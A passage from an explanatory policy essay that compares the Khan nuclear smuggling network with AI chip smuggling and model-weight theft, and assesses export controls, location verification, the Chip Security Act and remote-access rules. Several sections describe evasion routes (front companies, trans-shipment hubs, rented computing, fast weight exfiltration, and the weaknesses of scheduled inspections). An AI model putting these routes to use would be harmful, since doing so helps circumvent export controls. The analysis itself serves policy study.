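The best Chinese developers may not need much help of this kind. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A buyer without engineers like DeepSeek's would be more like Libya, with expensive equipment and too few people who could make it work.

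### How close is the match with the Khan network?

The table compares Khan's business, mainly the Libyan order, with the chip trade described above.

| | Khan network | AI chip smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Workshops in several countries, each making different parts | Nvidia designs most of the chips; other companies build the servers |
| Intermediaries | Tahir coordinated most of the suppliers | Dozens of separate sellers, plus front companies abroad |
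| Hubs | Dubai | Mainly Malaysia and Singapore, also Hong Kong |
| Do participants know the end use? | Some older suppliers did; many newer ones probably did not | Organisers allegedly know the chips are going to China, but may not know what they are for |
| What the buyer gets | Most of an enrichment plant, technical help and bomb documents | An ingredient; the buyer still needs a data centre, data and engineers |

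Chip smuggling looks more like Pakistan's buying in the 1970s than like Khan's sale to Libya, because a capable buyer orders particular goods through middlemen and does the rest of the work itself. The smugglers are easier to replace than Khan was, since many offer the same product and none supplies knowledge that the others lack. But they depend completely on manufacturers they do not control. Tahir could move his aluminium work from Turkey to Malaysia, but a smuggler who loses access to Nvidia's chips cannot get a machine shop to make them.

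None of these cases involves a network selling a complete dangerous AI system, with the model, the hardware and the people to run it. A buyer could come closest by combining a stolen copy of a dangerous model with rented computing, which would leave no cargo to intercept. The buyer might need only a small number of chips, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

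## Which of these methods could work against AI supply networks?

The methods that broke up the Khan network fit AI chips fairly well, rented computing less well and copied model weights hardly at all. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and sellers can keep checking on the chips after delivery. Stolen model weights don't pass through ports, where officials could seize them, and a government that confiscates one copy cannot know how many others exist. Know-how is also hard to control, because most of it spreads legally.

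### Infiltration

The CIA and MI6 were able to learn so much about Khan's business because a few people ran it for years. Tahir dealt with most of the suppliers for the Libyan order, so anyone who followed his contracts would find out about factories in several countries.

Chip smuggling has no central figure like Tahir. An informant in one front company could expose its suppliers and buyers but would probably know little about the dozens of other sellers. The biggest smugglers are the best targets, since large deals need accountants, freight agents and technicians, any of whom might talk. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Republican senator Mike Rounds said reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

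Rounds's Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information led to. On a $100 million fine, the smallest award would be $10 million, ten times what the CIA paid the Tinners. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which may be difficult with so few officers abroad.

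An informant could also help against the theft of model weights, but only if he gave a warning before the thief finished copying them. The CIA could let some of Khan's shipments go ahead because inspectors were later able to remove the parts from Libya, but nobody could take back a copied file in the same way.

Researchers have found one way to identify the chips used to train a model without an informant. Developers fill a model with random numbers when they start training it, and the numbers depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, recovered traces of these numbers from six open-weight models by four Chinese companies. The traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Financial Express'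 *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reported that the group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used, and it was right every time.

Inspectors recognised Urenco's design in Iran's centrifuges in much the same way. But the centrifuges were in Iran, whereas the weights do not show where the chips were. The companies could have rented the chips abroad, which appeared to be legal at the time. The method also needs published weights, so it would not work on a group that kept its model secret.

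### Interdiction in transit

Officials could stop the *BBC China* because they knew which containers they wanted and had time to arrange a friendly port. The parts had been in transit for weeks.

Officials would also have some time to act if the cargo were a thousand AI chips. The chips would fill about 125 servers, at eight per server, and the servers would have to travel as freight. By contrast, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can send it in about 2.2 hours.

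| | Libya's centrifuge parts | 1,000 AI chips | Weights of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Five 40-foot containers | About 125 servers | One terabyte of data |
| Time in transit | Weeks | Days by air, weeks by sea | About 2.2 hours |
| Who could stop it | The shipowner, the flag state or a port | Customs or a freight company | The developer's security staff |
| Does a seizure deprive the buyer? | Yes | Yes | Only if there is no other copy |

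A developer can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a thousandth of the speed, the same transfer would take about three months. A speed limit would not stop an employee with direct access from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the developer also has to limit who has that access.

Extra time does little to help customs officers who have no reason to open a crate. Servers bound for a smuggler look like legal ones, and the PSI's principles do not cover AI chips. Smugglers also use buyers who attract little suspicion. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases as well as through trans-shipment in Southeast Asia. Interdiction could still work with a tip about a particular shipment, as it did at Taranto. It cannot stop the use of rented computing, because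 the servers stay in place, and it cannot remove an engineer's knowledge.

### Checking where the chips are

Unlike centrifuge parts, chips can
 be located by their manufacturer after they arrive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

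If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Guangzhou in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because ordinary network problems also delay replies. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, since outsiders can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

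The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that the software for this method would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But chips cannot reply while they are in a crate or a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using the signals as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. A video tour costs less than a visit but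 is easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated footage.

Such a check might have exposed the company that kept its Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks and then moved them to China. At the least, the chips would have stopped responding to the check, and someone could have investigated.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no date for the requirement. The results would be available for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, but that is fewer than the roughly 140,000 that smugglers took into China in 2024, by Grunewald and Fist's median estimate. The requirement would apply to companies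 like Megaspeed, but a university or a front company in another business might escape it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report signs of diversion.

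Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill, and two others on chip exports, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but they had not when she wrote.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easy to believe. Nvidia also says the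 diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing China already has. That may be true of the known cases, but nobody knows how many others there are.

The Chinese government has a different objection. Its cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location checks could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, and Nvidia denied it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, notes that the text does not let officials require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip from working. This addresses the fear of sabotage better than the fear of surveillance, because foreign customers would still have to let an American company, and through it the American government, know where their chips are. Some may prefer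 to buy from a Chinese supplier.

The ban on kill switches also means a smuggled chip would keep working after the authorities located it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That would make smuggling much less attractive, but it would also give the United States the kind of power over foreign data centres that the Chinese regulator fears.

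The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its supporters hope, because the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a data centre could prepare for a scheduled visit, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. A chip could also be in the right place on inspection day and leave the country the following week.

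### Controls on rented computing

Location checks cannot catch a customer who rents computing power, because the chips are where they should be. A government has to rely on the data centre to ask who its customers are, much as it relied on Khan's suppliers to ask who was buying their goods. Those suppliers could say they had not known. WilmerHale reports that, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS presumes a chip supplier knows of a violation if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to check. This gives the supplier a strong reason to ask about the data centre's customers.

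The rule covers chips whose use changes after delivery, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder for a customer to split a large project into small ones. The Malaysian government may help too. Its trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to regulate computing as a service. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power, but it had not become law by November. Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the new controls. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, also covers remote access.

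Privacy is a harder problem. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. To confirm that a customer qualifies, the operator may have to look at what the customer is running, which a business with trade secrets will resist. Compliance also takes up honest customers' time. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said that customers who had passed every check now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worried about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

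### Turning the customer

Libya disarmed mainly to end its isolation, and it gave up a programme that had produced little. By contrast, the Chinese companies that buy smuggled chips make valuable products with them, and their government wants China to lead in AI. No offer that the United States is likely to make would persuade China to give up the technology.

A more modest bargain might be possible, in which buyers get legal access to chips in return for checks on how they use them. O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, as described in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), goes some way towards this. Participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out. O'Keefe modelled the idea on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

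American policy is moving away from such a bargain with China. Nvidia says it has stopped selling China its H200, the best chip the rules allowed, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. Chinese buyers have no reason to accept inspections if they expect to be refused the chips anyway.

The countries that smugglers pass through are easier to influence. The United States was able to press Pakistan to confine Khan because Pakistan valued American support. Malaysia and Singapore similarly want to keep receiving American chips. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them.

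None of this would work on a group that wanted to do harm with a dangerous model, because such a group would have no trade to lose. Even a thief who changed his mind could not prove that he had deleted every copy of the weights.

### Prosecution

Khan's partners mostly received light punishments because of gaps in the law and in the evidence. Malaysia had not banned what they did, and Swiss prosecutors had to show that the Tinners knew the equipment was for weapons. American prosecutors have an easier task in a chip case, because they must prove that the defendant deliberately sent the chips somewhere he was not allowed to, but not what the buyer meant to do with them. Invoices and emails may be enough to prove that. The penalties are also heavier, and Greg Lui, the Californian accused of smuggling servers, could spend far longer in prison than the Tinners did.

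But American courts can try only the people they can get hold of. A buyer in China is safe from arrest as long as he stays there, and he can find another middleman. Convictions should have more effect on established companies, which have other business to lose. Political pressure can also change these companies' behaviour. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement and a new chief compliance officer after news reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led to scrutiny of the company's exports in Congress.

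Prosecution can also discourage people from stealing weights or trade secrets, but it comes after the theft and does not recover what was stolen.

### A voluntary coalition

The PSI has been most useful where governments already had the power to act and needed a quick way to ask each other for help. Joining required little of them. A coalition to control AI chips would need far fewer members than the PSI, because the industry depends on a handful of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make essential machines for chip factories. Smugglers could not replace any of these companies with a machine shop like the one in Shah Alam, Malaysia, that made centrifuge parts for Khan's network.

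But these suppliers would lose a lot of business. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. The Match Act, the third measure in the defence package, would press allied governments to restrict sales anyway. As introduced in April 2026, it gave them 150 days to adopt controls like America's, after which the United States would apply its own rules to foreign goods containing American technology (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). The version in the defence package would still have American officials negotiate first and then impose controls abroad. Congress dropped a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies would instead need American permission to service them.

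The Match Act would probably produce results faster than the PSI's loose promises, but an ally that complies under threat has less reason to look for violations or share what it learns. Much of the PSI's value has come from countries doing these things willingly.

Even a united group of suppliers could be deceived. CSIS reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A coalition would help members compare suspicious orders. It would do little to limit the spread of model weights, because anyone with a copy can supply others.

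### A duty on every state

The Security Council could impose Resolution 1540 on every state because governments already broadly agreed on what nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were and did not want private groups to have them. No treaty defines which AI systems are forbidden. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, and both are trying to build the most capable systems, so neither is likely to accept a definition that would restrict its own work.

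*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that draws on the NPT, IAEA inspections and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would keep a register of chips from the factory to the user, license buyers, limit production and build restrictions into the chips. The proposal defines the danger by the amount of computing used in training, so regulators would intervene when a training run passed a threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

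A computing threshold is easier to check than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. But it is a much less reliable guide than the enrichment level of uranium, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas better software does not reduce the amount of highly enriched uranium a bomb needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that experts regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do. The threshold would also not stop anyone from running a finished model.

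They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a system, and that some of the hardware is not ready. A global register would raise the same privacy objections as the Chip Security Act, on a larger scale. It would also work only if China took part, because Chinese factories could otherwise supply unregistered chips.

For now, a duty like the one in Resolution 1540 could more easily cover conduct that governments already dislike, such as stealing model weights or lying about a shipment's destination. That would help in countries with weak laws, but it would not settle which AI systems are too dangerous to build or share.

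### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which nuclear methods are unlikely to work for AI.

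The most important difference for AI chips is that many companies have good, lawful reasons to buy 10,000 of them, whereas nobody had an innocent reason to order 10,000 P-2 centrifuges in secret.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, think an AI agreement comparable to the NPT is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. They compare two attempts to control nuclear technology. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded in 1968, when the two superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. American chip controls could make an agreement on AI harder to reach, because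 they are openly meant to keep China behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that states might instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The strikes on Iran suggest one limit to this approach. They stopped enrichment, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly stop a training run while copies of the weights survived elsewhere.

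Open-weight models are another problem with no close nuclear equivalent. They trail the best closed models by only months, so a group that fails to steal a closed model may soon be able to download one with similar abilities. A government that stops smugglers from getting a closed model's weights may therefore only delay them by those months. The delay could be longer for a dangerous ability that developers remove from open models before release, but others may be able to restore it once they have the weights.

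### Is a delay worth having?

The best reply to these objections is that training a leading model still takes a large amount of computing. UnemploymentLabs estimated that two of the Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. The group is not confident in its chip counts, but even a low figure implies hundreds of servers running continuously in buildings with a large power supply, which are much easier to find than a file. Tighter chip controls could also slow the development of open-weight models and increase their lag behind closed ones.

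If the same study's findings are right, the controls in place before November 2026 did not stop four Chinese companies from using chips that Nvidia could not sell to China without a licence, whether by smuggling them or renting them abroad. The new rule on remote access should make large-scale renting harder, but it is too early to know how well it works.

Whether a delay is useful depends on what happens in the meantime. Libya's lack of rotors left time for negotiations, and the programme ended before the centrifuges could run. Khan's faulty designs slowed Iran down, but Iran used the time to develop better machines. With AI, a delay of a few months could give software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, or give governments time to prepare for its misuse. The delay would help only if some of that work began before the danger was obvious.

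Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, takes a similar warning from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got through its security, and he expects important ideas about AI would leak even from laboratories guarded as closely as Los Alamos. A leading developer might therefore have very little time before its rivals caught up. Ord concludes that developers should not put off safety research until they are ahead.
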